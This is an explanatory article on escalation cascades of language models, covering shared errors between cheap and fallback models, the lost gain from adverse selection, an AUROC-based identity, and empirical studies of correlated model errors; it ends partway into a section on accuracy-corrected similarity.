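# Shared errors between the small and large models of an escalation pipeline

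## What does it mean for two models in an escalation pipeline to share a blind spot?

A cascade is a pipeline of AI models in which a cheap model answers every input first and the system passes some of those inputs to another model. The second model, called the fallback, is usually larger and more expensive. Most of the cascades discussed here use large language models, which generate text in reply to a question or an instruction. Running a large one is slow and expensive, and *Speculative cascades* (Narasimhan and Menon, 2025) presents cascades as one way to cut the cost. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) points to earlier uses in computer vision, such as detecting objects in images.

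Two models share a blind spot when they tend to fail on the same inputs. Escalation can improve the result only where the small model is wrong and the large model is right. When an input that both models get wrong is escalated, the operator pays for a second wrong answer.

### How a cascade handles one input

Suppose a company runs a cascade that answers factual questions from the public. Each question goes through up to four steps.

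1. The cheap model writes an answer.
2. The system computes a confidence score, a number that it derives from the cheap model's output.
3. The system compares the score with a threshold that the operator set in advance. If the score reaches the threshold, the cheap model's answer goes out to the user and the question counts as a kept input.
4. If the score falls below the threshold, the system escalates the question. The fallback answers it, and that answer replaces the cheap model's.

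Papers often say "deferral" for escalation, and Jitkrittum and colleagues call the test in step 3 the deferral rule.

*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) lists the main ways to get a confidence score. The system can combine the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word or word fragment it produces. It can also ask the model how sure it is, or put the same question to the model several times and check whether the answers agree. Some researchers instead train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) points out that repeated sampling adds computation even for inputs that the system doesn't escalate, because it must draw all the samples before it can decide.

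All of these scores come from the cheap model alone. Pishehvar and colleagues stress that such a score carries no direct information about the fallback. It may carry some indirect information, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. A low score is therefore evidence that the cheap model is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the fallback will do better.

The threshold controls the escalation rate, the share of all inputs that go to the fallback. The cascade for scoring student work in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) sends a grading decision to the large model whenever the small model's stated confidence falls below the threshold. Raising the threshold sends more decisions to the large model and increases the cost.

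An escalated input costs more than a single call to the fallback, because the operator has already paid for the cheap model's attempt. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) add up the money and delay from every model that an input passes through. They contrast cascades with routers, which pick one model for each input before any model has answered. With a router, the operator never pays for a discarded answer, but the router can't use a model's answer to decide which model to pick.

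### Four outcomes for one input

Grading both models on the same input gives four possible outcomes, since each model is either right or wrong. The names "rescue" and "harm" come from *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The questions below are invented.

*Both right.* "What is the capital of Norway?" Both models answer Oslo. Escalating this question buys the same answer again at a higher price.

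In a rescue, the large model correctly answers a question that the small model got wrong. For example, the question might be "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:15 the same day, in the same time zone. How long is the journey?" The small model answers four hours and 35 minutes, and the large model gives the correct answer, three hours and 35 minutes.

Larger models are better on average but not on every question, so escalation can do harm by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. For example, when asked how many days February 1900 had in the Gregorian calendar, the small model correctly answers 28. The large model answers 29 because it applies the rule that years divisible by four are leap years and misses the exception for most century years.

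In a joint error, both models get the same question wrong. For example, both answer Venus when asked which planet is nearest to Earth, averaged over time. The correct answer is Mercury. Venus comes closest at its nearest approach, but it spends long stretches on the far side of the Sun.

The outcome depends on the input and the pair of models, not on whether the system escalates. When the system keeps an input, a rescue means it missed a correction the fallback would have made, and a harm means it avoided a mistake the fallback would have introduced.

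The table gives invented counts for 1,000 questions, of which the cascade escalates 300.

| Outcome | Cheap model | Fallback | Effect of escalating | All 1,000 inputs | The 300 escalated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | right | right | none | 700 | 100 |
| Rescue | wrong | right | one more right answer | 120 | 80 |
| Harm | right | wrong | one fewer right answer | 30 | 10 |
| Joint error | wrong | wrong | none | 150 | 110 |

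The cheap model alone gets 730 questions right, the 700 that both models get right plus the 30 that only it gets right (the harms). Escalation adds 80 rescues and loses 10 right answers to harms, so the cascade gets 800 right. Escalating the other 210 questions doesn't change the total. If a call to the cheap model costs one unit and a call to the fallback costs ten, the cascade spends 1,000 units on the cheap model and 3,000 on the fallback. It spends 2,100 of the fallback units on those 210 questions, more than half of which are joint errors.

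A better confidence score would not necessarily remove the waste. Even a score that flagged all 270 of the cheap model's errors and nothing else would send the 150 joint errors to the fallback, along with the 120 that the fallback would correct. Wang and colleagues point out that escalating whatever the cheap model probably got wrong is the right policy only if the fallback never errs. In Jitkrittum and colleagues' analysis, when a call to the fallback is expensive enough, the ideal rule escalates an input only if the cheap model is wrong and the fallback is right. On these numbers, that rule would make 120 calls instead of 270 and end with the same 850 right answers. Nobody can run it, because it requires knowing the correct answer beforehand.

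The small and large models tend to fail together on inputs that a confidence score is likely to escalate. Pishehvar and colleagues describe a pattern in which both models succeed on easy questions, only the large model succeeds on medium ones, and both fail on hard ones. A rule that escalates the hardest-looking questions first will therefore start with those the large model can't fix. How much accuracy a cascade loses this way depends on how often the large model errs on the inputs it receives.

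### Both wrong, or wrong in the same way

A "shared blind spot" can mean that both models are wrong on an input, or that both give the same wrong answer. Papers on correlated errors measure one or sometimes both, so it matters which meaning a result is based on.

For accuracy, only joint errors matter, meaning questions that both models get wrong. Suppose that on the planet question the small model answers Venus and the large model answers Mars. The answers no longer match, but the user gets a wrong answer whichever one the pipeline returns. In the invented example, the 150 joint errors limit every possible escalation rule to at most 850 right answers out of 1,000, however many of the wrong answers match.

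Some joint errors will occur by chance. The cheap model errs on 270 of the 1,000 questions and the fallback on 180, so if their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 49 questions. The table shows 150 joint errors, about three times as many, and this kind of excess makes "blind spot" a fair description.

Matching wrong answers also go unnoticed. On an escalated input, the system has two answers and can compare them with almost no extra computation. If one answer is Venus and the other is Mars, at least one is wrong, and the operator can send the question to a person. If both are Venus, the match looks like confirmation, even if the answer is wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) explains that disagreement between models is strong evidence that something deserves a look, while agreement is weak evidence of correctness because models share training data and defaults.

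The main reason to compare models is that the first model can be confidently wrong, in which case its own uncertainty gives no warning. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes having a second model evaluate the first model's answer and treating disagreement as a sign of error. This check misses the error if the second model would have given the same wrong answer. A panel of models has the same limit. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the problems on which every model on the panel agrees and is wrong, which no check based on agreement can flag.

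A cascade is more exposed to shared errors than a panel, because when it keeps the small model's answer, there is no second answer to compare. Running the large model on a sample of these inputs and counting disagreements would miss every case in which it repeats the small model's mistake. Using the large model as a grader has the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake itself, which inflates the accuracy it reports. Finding these errors requires grading answers against an independent source of truth.

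The two senses also call for different measurements. The joint error rate is the share of all inputs on which both models fail. Kim and colleagues instead look only at the inputs where both fail and measure how often the wrong answers match. Either number can be high while the other is low. For example, two excellent models might fail together on ten questions in 1,000 and give the same wrong answer on all ten, while two poor models might fail together on 400 and rarely match. A high matching rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a cascade can gain.

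The format of the question also affects how often wrong answers match. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so there is no difference between both models being wrong and both giving the same wrong answer. A multiple-choice question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that err at random would match on a third of the questions they both get wrong. When the answer is a number that could take thousands of values, a chance match is very unlikely, and a repeated wrong figure points to a common cause. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a study of models that grade text against a rubric, separates "wrong" from "repeats the same wrong answer" and compares the rate of repetition with the rate that independent errors would produce.

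### Three baselines for a cascade's gain

A claim that a cascade "improves accuracy" is incomplete without a baseline. Researchers use three main baselines, and the invented cascade, with its 80% accuracy, fares differently against each.

The cascade scores seven points higher than the small model alone, which scores 73%. This comparison is lenient because a cascade beats the small model whenever escalation corrects more answers than it spoils. If the large model is clearly stronger, this will usually happen even with a useless confidence score.

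Random escalation at the same rate provides a baseline for judging the score. An operator who escalated 300 of the 1,000 questions at random would expect to catch 36 rescues and nine harms, 30% of each, for an accuracy of 75.7%. The cascade's accuracy is 4.3 points higher, so its score finds better candidates than chance. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, cautions that equal escalation rates need not mean equal spending. Providers charge by the length of text, so the same number of calls costs more if the score tends to select long questions.

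The best single model is the more demanding baseline. The fallback alone gets 820 questions right, the 700 that both models get right plus all 120 rescues, so the cascade trails it by two points. Although the cascade chose its escalations well, how its accuracy compares with the fallback's depends on the inputs it kept. Rao and Callison-Burch observe that a cascade gains over its fallback only on kept inputs that the cheap model alone gets right. This cascade kept 20 such inputs, which are the harms it avoided, but it also kept 40 that the fallback would have rescued.

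Shared errors limit how much an escalation pipeline can improve on the fallback alone. Of the fallback's 180 errors, 150 are joint errors, which choosing between the two models cannot fix. The small model answers the other 30 questions correctly, so even a perfect escalation rule could beat the fallback by only three points. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend calculating this margin before testing any score, because a benchmark with a small margin is hardly worth a full evaluation.

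The cascade can still be worth using when it is less accurate than the fallback. It costs 4,000 units, compared with 10,000 for sending everything to the fallback, and makes 20 more errors, so it saves 300 units per additional error. In their economic evaluation, Zellinger and Thomson define the "price of error" as the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake. Ignoring delay, the cascade is the better choice if the operator's price of error is below 300 units, and sending everything to the fallback is better if it is higher.

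Authors also disagree about which models can count as the best single model. Rao and Callison-Burch choose the most accurate candidate regardless of cost, while Bouchard considers only models that fit the budget. If the budget is four units per question and no third model is available, Bouchard's rule excludes the fallback because it exceeds the budget, leaving the cheap model as the best single model. The same cascade then gains seven points under Bouchard's definition and loses two under Rao and Callison-Burch's.

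## How much accuracy does a shared blind spot take from escalation?

A model's published error rate usually covers a whole benchmark, including the easy questions. The fallback in a cascade gets a harder mix, so it tends to err more often than its published rate suggests. Its error rate on the escalated inputs is called its conditional error rate. The lost gain is the accuracy the cascade loses because the conditional error rate is higher than the fallback's error rate on all inputs.

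### The cascade's error rate

For each input, let D be 1 if the cascade escalates it and 0 if the cascade keeps it. Let E_S be 1 if the small model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let E_L be the same for the large model, using the answer it would have given when the cascade keeps the input. The averages of D, E_S and E_L over all inputs are the escalation rate d, the small model's error rate e_S and the large model's error rate e_L.

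A kept input is an error when the cheap model is wrong, and an escalated input is an error when the fallback is wrong. The cascade's error on one input is therefore

(1 − D)·E_S + D·E_L

and its error rate is the average of this expression. The average of D·E_L is the share of all inputs that the cascade escalates and the fallback gets wrong. If escalation had nothing to do with the fallback's errors, that share would be d·e_L, just as two separate coin flips both land heads a quarter of the time. The covariance Cov(D, E_L) is the actual share minus d·e_L. Cov(D, E_S) is the same difference for the cheap model. Writing each product as its unrelated value plus its covariance gives

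cascade error rate = (1 − d)·e_S + d·e_L − Cov(D, E_S) + Cov(D, E_L)

The first two terms are the error rate of a cascade that escalates at random. Cov(D, E_S) is the improvement that comes from escalating inputs the cheap model gets wrong. Cov(D, E_L) is the lost gain, and it has a simple form:

lost gain = d × (conditional error rate − e_L)

In *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, Zellinger and Thomson (2024) expressed the comparison with random escalation as a difference between these two covariances. They gave the full formula and its proof a year later in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*.

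The 2024 paper describes two opposing effects of escalating difficult inputs. The small model's error rate falls because it answers only the easier inputs, while the large model's rises because it answers only the harder ones. Escalating by difficulty therefore beats escalating at random only if difficulty reduces the small model's accuracy more than the large model's. To show that models have difficulty with the same inputs, Zellinger and Thomson tested three sizes of Llama 3, Meta's family of language models, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They used the smallest model's confidence to predict whether each of the three would be right. When that confidence was low, all three were less accurate, though the larger models' accuracy fell less.

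In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, Zellinger and Thomson call the rise in the fallback's error rate "adverse selection". The term comes from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy are often those most likely to claim, so an insurer that sets its price for the average person loses money. Similarly, an operator who predicts a cascade's accuracy from the fallback's average error rate overestimates it, because the fallback makes more errors on the queries escalated to it.

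The same correlation can be useful in a cascade that may abstain from answering. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) proposes letting the small model abstain without escalating the query when its uncertainty suggests that the large model would abstain too. On average, this cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, and raised the abstention rate by 4.1%.

### An example with 1,000 questions

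Suppose a cheap model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, its fallback gets 100 wrong, and 80 of these are joint errors, meaning both models get them wrong. The cascade escalates 400 questions, including 240 that the cheap model got wrong. Of those 240, 64 are joint errors. The escalated questions also include five harms, where the cheap model was right and the fallback is wrong.

| Outcome | All 1,000 questions | 400 escalated | 600 kept |
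|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 155 | 525 |
| Rescue | 220 | 176 | 44 |
| Harm | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Joint error | 80 | 64 | 16 |

The small model makes 60 errors on the questions it keeps, and the large model makes 69 on the questions escalated to it. The pipeline therefore makes 129 errors in total, and its accuracy is 87.1%.

The fallback's conditional error rate is 69 out of 400, or 17.25%, compared with 10% over all questions. If its errors had been unrelated to escalation, it would have made 40 errors on the 400 questions, and the cascade would have reached 90.0%. The lost gain is the difference, 2.9 points. (The 90.0% matches the fallback's own accuracy only by coincidence.)

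The formula gives the same result:

- error rate under random escalation: 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.220
- Cov(D, E_S) = 0.240 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.120
- Cov(D, E_L) = 0.069 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.029
- cascade error rate: 0.220 − 0.120 + 0.029 = 0.129

If we count only the small model's errors, escalating by confidence score beats random escalation by 12 points. The large model's extra errors reduce that advantage by about a quarter.

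Shared errors also increase the number of large-model calls needed for each extra right answer. The cascade makes 400 such calls and gets 171 more questions right than the small model alone (176 rescues minus five harms), or 2.3 calls per extra right answer. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the same 400 calls would have produced 200 extra right answers, at two calls each.

The 600 questions the cascade kept were easy for both models, the reverse of the adverse selection among escalated questions. The fallback would have erred on 31 of them (5.2%), while the small model erred on 60. Those 29 additional errors account for the whole difference in errors between the cascade and the fallback working alone.

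The fallback errs on 17.25% of the questions it answers, but it answers only 40% of all questions, so it contributes 6.9 points to the cascade's total error rate of 12.9%. The cheap model contributes the other 6.0 points. A stage's error rate is easy to confuse with its contribution, but only the contributions add up to the cascade's error rate. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) makes this distinction and gives an example of a stage that errs on 20% of the answers it accepts but adds only 2 points to the total.

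### Independent and nested errors

The maximum accuracy of any escalation rule depends on how often both models are wrong on the same question, even if the small model's error rate stays at 30% and the large model's at 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 3% of questions, so a rule that always chose a correct answer when either model gave one would reach 97% accuracy.

At the other extreme, the cheap model also makes every mistake that the fallback makes, so the errors are nested. All 100 fallback errors are then joint errors, and even a perfect choice between the two answers reaches only 90% accuracy, the same as the fallback alone. Such a cascade can still save money.

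The table compares these extremes with the worked example. In every column, the cascade escalates 80% of the cheap model's errors and about 23% of its right answers, whether or not the fallback is right.

| | Independent errors | Worked example | Nested errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint errors | 30 | 80 | 100 |
| Rescues | 270 | 220 | 200 |
| Harms | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a perfect choice | 97% | 92% | 90% |
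| Fallback errors on the 400 escalated questions | 40 | 69 | 80 |
| Conditional error rate | 10% | 17.25% | 20% |
| Cascade accuracy | 90.0% | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| Lost gain | 0 points | 2.9 points | 4.0 points |

Going from independent errors to the worked example lowers the limit by five points, but the cascade loses only 2.9 because overlap removes harms as well as rescues. With both error rates fixed, each additional joint error means one fewer rescue and one fewer harm. The example has 50 more joint errors than the independent case, so it has 50 fewer of each. The cascade escalates 80% of the small model's errors, so it loses 40 of the rescues. It also escalates about 23% of the small model's right answers, so it avoids about 11 of the harms, for a net loss of about 29 answers.

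If the score carries no information about the fallback beyond what it indicates about the cheap model, the lost gain equals Cov(D, E_S) times the difference between the fallback's error rate where the cheap model is wrong and its error rate where the cheap model is right. In the example, these rates are 80 out of 300 (26.7%) and 20 out of 700 (2.9%), a difference of 23.8 points. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.238 gives the same lost gain of 2.9 points, up to rounding.

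The shortcut also shows that a small lost gain isn't a goal in itself. Random escalation has no lost gain, because it gives the fallback an ordinary mix of questions, but the cascade in the example would reach only 78% accuracy. A perfect detector of the cheap model's errors would escalate exactly 300 questions. The lost gain would rise to five points, but accuracy would still rise to 92%, because the benefit from finding the cheap model's errors grows faster than the loss.

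Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, assume that the two models' errors are nested. They take the small model to be strictly less capable than the large one, so that it makes all the large model's mistakes and some of its own. They support this with scaling laws, the finding that performance improves with model size. Their method, Gatekeeper, gives the small model extra training that keeps it confident where it is right and spreads its probabilities evenly over the possible answers where it is wrong.

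Under this assumption, the pair can at best match the large model's accuracy, and the aim is to do so with fewer calls to the large model. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a small model that needs a fifth of the large model's computation. Escalating everything then takes 1.2 times as much computation as using the large model alone. With the nested errors in the table, escalating only the small model's 300 errors would take 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 times as much and still reach 90% accuracy, although a third of those calls would correct nothing.

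Scaling laws can't support an assumption as strong as nested errors, because they describe average performance and not individual inputs. The assumption also rules out any chance that a cascade could be more accurate than its fallback. In the worked example, which has 20 harms, a cascade could reach at most 92% accuracy, two points above the fallback. The training method doesn't need the assumption, since its objective depends on whether the small model is right.

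### Bouchard's identity for all escalation rates

The lost gain also depends on which of the cheap model's errors the score selects. In the worked example, the cascade escalates 400 questions, including 240 of the cheap model's 300 errors. If the 60 errors it misses are all joint errors and it escalates no harms, accuracy is 92.0%. If the 60 are all rescues and it escalates every harm, accuracy is 84.0%. The two cascades get the same result on any measure of how well the score detects the cheap model's errors at this threshold.

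A common measure of a score's quality is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bouchard proved an identity that uses this measure twice. For two models, write a_S and a_L for the accuracies of the cheap model and the fallback. AUROC_S measures how well the cheap model's confidence score separates the cheap model's own right and wrong answers. AUROC_L takes the same score and measures how well it separates the fallback's right and wrong answers. Then

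average gain over random escalation = a_S(1 − a_S)(AUROC_S − 1/2) − a_L(1 − a_L)(AUROC_L − 1/2)

The gain is averaged over every escalation rate from 0 to 100%. Suppose the small model has an accuracy of 0.7 and the large model 0.9, as in the worked example, and the score has an AUROC of 0.8 for the small model and 0.7 for the large one. The small model's term is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063, and the large model's is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018. The average gain is the difference, 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points.

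The proof ranks all inputs by confidence, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. At an escalation rate t, the cascade escalates every input ranked below t, so it escalates an input of rank r at a fraction 1 − r of all possible rates. Random escalation would send that input to the large model half the time on average, so using the confidence score changes its chance of escalation by 1/2 − r. Multiplying that change by the effect of escalating the input (+1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm, 0 otherwise) and averaging over all inputs gives the covariance of rank with the small model's correctness minus the covariance of rank with the large model's correctness.

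The last step turns each covariance into an AUROC. Each model's covariance equals a(1 − a), where a is its accuracy, times the gap in average rank between its right and wrong answers. That gap is always AUROC − 1/2. For example, with an accuracy of 0.7 and an AUROC of 0.8, right answers have an average rank of 0.59 and wrong ones 0.29, a gap of 0.3.

The identity is thus the covariance formula averaged over all thresholds, and the fallback's term is the average lost gain, which is 1.8 points in the calculation above. This average includes escalation rates near 0 and 100%, where the lost gain disappears because the cascade sends the fallback almost nothing or almost everything. The loss at a threshold an operator would choose can therefore be larger. Bouchard similarly notes that AUROC alone doesn't determine accuracy at any single threshold. The identity also assumes that each answer is either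 right or wrong and that no scores tie.

### Why tracking difficulty raises both terms

A score can separate right from wrong answers because it reflects something particular to the small model, such as a gap in its knowledge of Norwegian geography, or because it reflects how hard the question is for any model. A score that reflects general difficulty ranks easy questions highest, and both models' right answers are concentrated there. It therefore raises both AUROC_S and AUROC_L, and the rise in AUROC_L cancels part of the improvement in the small model's term.

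Suppose the errors are nested, with 700 easy questions that both models get right, 200 medium ones that only the large model gets right, and 100 hard ones that both get wrong. The small model's accuracy is again 70% and the large model's is 90%. Each of the three scores below perfectly separates the small model's right answers from its wrong ones. The scores differ only in the order in which the cascade escalates the small model's errors.

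| Order of escalation | AUROC_S | AUROC_L | Cheap model's term | Fallback's term | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, then medium, then easy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.5 points | 4.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Hard and medium mixed, then easy | 1.00 | 0.89 | 10.5 points | 3.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Medium, then hard, then easy | 1.00 | 0.78 | 10.5 points | 2.5 points | 8.0 points |

Escalating the hardest questions first does worst. If the budget covers only 100 escalations, they all go to hard questions and correct nothing. With the same budget, the mixed order would correct about 67 answers, and starting with the medium questions would correct 100.

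Bouchard tested the effect with artificial confidence scores for eight language models. He built each score from the model's recorded right and wrong answers plus random noise, then replaced part of the correctness signal with the question's difficulty, measured as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. He kept the AUROC for the model's own answers at about 0.9. The results below are for cascades of at most two models on MMLU and on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

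| Benchmark | Signal | AUROC for the fallback | Average gain over random escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | the model's own correctness | 0.66 | 4.3 points |
| MMLU | as much difficulty as possible | 0.89 | 1.3 points |
| MATH | the model's own correctness | 0.72 | 2.9 points |
| MATH | as much difficulty as possible | 0.93 | −0.7 points |

On MATH, a score that predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.9 did worse than random escalation, averaged over escalation rates. These figures come from one random draw of the scores, and the search could choose different pairs of models as the score changed, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

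A negative gain is possible because the identity gives the two AUROCs different weights. Each weight is a(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy, so it is largest at 50% accuracy and falls to zero at 0 or 100%. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, the cheapest of Bouchard's models was right 4.4% of the time and the most accurate 38.2%. With the cheapest as the small model and the most accurate as the fallback, the weights are 0.042 and 0.236, so the fallback's AUROC counts more than five times as much. For this pair, a score with an AUROC of 0.9 for the small model would do worse on average than random escalation if its AUROC for the fallback were above about 0.57.

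### When the fallback's term is small enough to ignore

In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson claim that the fallback's covariance is in practice far smaller than the cheap model's. They therefore predict how well a cascade will work from Cov(D, E_S) alone, which they call the "cascade error reduction". If they are right, an operator can judge a score without checking how the fallback does on the escalated inputs.

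The claim holds when the fallback rarely errs. The cascade can escalate at most all of the inputs the fallback gets wrong, so the lost gain can't exceed e_L(1 − d). At an escalation rate of 40%, a fallback that errs on 2% of inputs can reduce the gain by at most 1.2 points, however closely its errors match the cheap model's. The claim also holds if the two models' errors are only weakly related and the score mostly reflects the cheap model's own weaknesses. The worked example meets neither condition. Its fallback covariance is 2.9 points and the cheap model's is 12, so ignoring the fallback's term would overstate the gain over random escalation by about a third.

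Zellinger and Thomson tested the claim under conditions that favoured it. They compared three cheap models on the hardest MATH questions, always with Alibaba's Qwen3 235B as the fallback. Qwen3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and the reasoning models in their study made far fewer errors than the others. The cheap model with the highest Cov(D, E_S) produced the best cascade. This shows that the measure can rank cheap models for a fixed fallback, which requires only that the fallback's covariance be similar for all of them. It doesn't show that the covariance is small for other fallbacks.

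Bouchard's results with real confidence scores show that the two terms can nearly cancel. On MATH, his two-model cascades gained only 0.26 to 0.36 points over random escalation, depending on which of seven scores they used. One of these scores had an AUROC of 0.635 for the cheap model and 0.626 for the fallback. His models' accuracies on MATH ranged from 14.5% to 81.8%. For any accuracy in that range, an AUROC of 0.635 makes the cheap model's term at least 1.7 points, so the fallback's term must have cancelled most of it. The terms were further apart on TriviaQA, where the same seven scores gained 2.3 to 3.2 points.

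The two papers used different models, scores and selections of MATH problems, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The quality of the fallback is a likely reason for the difference. Bouchard's most accurate model on MATH still got 18.2% of the problems wrong. With that error rate and 40% of problems escalated, shared errors could reduce the gain from escalation by up to 10.9 points, so an operator with such a fallback can't assume the loss is small.

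## How often do related models fail on the same inputs, and why?

Escalation helps less when the two models' errors overlap more, and this overlap can't be calculated from their separate accuracy figures. Several research groups have compared many models' answers to the same questions and found much more overlap than expected by chance, even between models from different developers. The causes are harder to identify, because shared training data, difficult questions and faulty answer keys can all produce the same pattern.

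### Matching wrong answers in more than 350 models

Kim and colleagues compared models' answers from three sources. They took 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a site that hosts open models. They took 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand for comparison.

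The matching rate for a pair of models is the share of their joint errors on which both gave the same wrong answer. It averaged 60% across pairs on the Helm leaderboard, compared with one third expected by chance. On the HuggingFace leaderboard it averaged 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. The rate exceeded chance for every pair on HuggingFace and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

A few pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Llama 3.1 70B and a Llama vision model built on a related language model did so on 97% of the Helm questions they both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects those two models, so buying from two companies doesn't guarantee getting two different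 models.

A regression then estimates which traits go with a higher matching rate. The résumé task has no right answers, so its figures are correlations between two models' deviations from the human rating.

| | HuggingFace | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pair from different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
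| Size gap larger by one standard deviation | −0.022 | no data | no data |
| Both models more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |
| Share of variation explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

On HuggingFace, the predicted matching rate is 39.8% for two models with different companies and architectures, and 54.0% for two that share both. On Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match 13.6 percentage points more often, about six times the estimated increase for sharing a company. For résumés, the estimated effect of sharing a company could easily be due to chance.

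These estimates describe which traits occur together, not what would happen if a developer changed one of them. The published standard errors are also too small, because the regression treats 60,726 pairs as independent observations even though each of the 349 models appears in 348 of them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) ran a different regression on overlapping groups of three models and found that treating the groups as independent made the error margin about three times too narrow.

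### From matching answers to joint errors

The matching rate doesn't show how often both models err. Kim and colleagues don't report how often that happens, but their appendix contains enough data to estimate it. On Helm, an average pair of models from different companies gives the same answer to 69.0% of all questions, 24.0% of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong, and 60.2% of the questions that both get wrong.

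1. The models disagree on about 31% of all questions, and at least one of them must be wrong each time. On questions where at least one is wrong, they disagree 76% of the time. At least one is therefore wrong on 0.31 / 0.76, or about 41% of all questions.
2. They give the same wrong answer on 24% of that 41%, or 9.8% of all questions.
3. Those matching answers are 60.2% of the joint errors, so the joint error rate is about 16%.
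4. The two error rates add up to 41% plus 16%, because joint errors count once for each model. Each model therefore errs on about 29% of questions.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 29% | 54% |
| Joint error rate | 16% | 41% |
| Joint error rate if errors were unrelated | 8% | 29% |
| One model's error rate where the other is wrong | 57% | 75% |

Joint errors are about twice as common as they would be by chance on Helm and 1.4 times as common on HuggingFace. These estimates are rough because they combine averages from three regressions and assume that the two models are equally accurate. In a cascade, the fallback is normally the better model, so its error rate on the cheap model's mistakes should be lower than the rate in the last row.

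### Pairs from the same developer and from different ones

Chen measured joint failure directly on 15 models that were current in mid-2026, using the error correlation, which compares two models' right-or-wrong records on the same questions. The correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when both models fail on exactly the same questions. The easy mix in the table combines four benchmarks on which most of the models score highly. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with more answer options.

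| Questions | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mix | 0.528 | 0.459 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.402 | 0.380 |

The correlation between two models' errors determines how far their joint errors exceed the number expected by chance. If two models each err on 10% of the easy mix, chance alone would produce 10 joint errors per 1,000 questions. Chen's correlations imply 51 for models from different developers and 58 for models from the same one. If both err on 20% of MMLU-Pro, chance would produce 40, while the correlations imply 101 for different developers and 104 for the same one. Using models from different developers would remove only a few joint errors per 1,000 and leave dozens more than chance predicts.

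The worked example in the previous section is close to these measurements, with an error correlation of 0.36.

Chen's comparison within families covers only nine of the 105 model pairs, because only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have more than one model in the pool, with three each. These pairs do resemble those in an escalation pipeline, since each company's models range from cheap to expensive. Chen didn't repeat the runs to see how much the gap varies, and a difference of 0.022 on 200 MMLU-Pro questions could be noise. The gap is wider on the easy mix, which Chen attributes to developers' models having characteristic strengths and weaknesses across subjects.

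In 2025, Zellinger and Thomson compared older models' confidence rather than their errors. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of question pairs that two models rank in the same order of confidence minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.55 means that the models rank about 78% of the pairs in the same order.

| Pair | Developers | Rank correlation of confidence |
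|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | same | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B | different | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 70B | same | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B | different | 0.46 |

Family makes a visible difference when models are nearly the same size, as with Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. But GPT-4o was as close to another company's large model as to the small model in its own family. Size had a clear effect within the Llama family, where the correlation with the 405B model's confidence on MMLU rose from 0.21 for the 1B model to 0.57 for the 70B model. A very small, cheap model may therefore agree less with the fallback model about which questions are hard, although its confidence may also just be less informative in general.

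### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Comparing overlap between weak and strong models requires a correction for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. For two models with 50% accuracy, the figure is only 50%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

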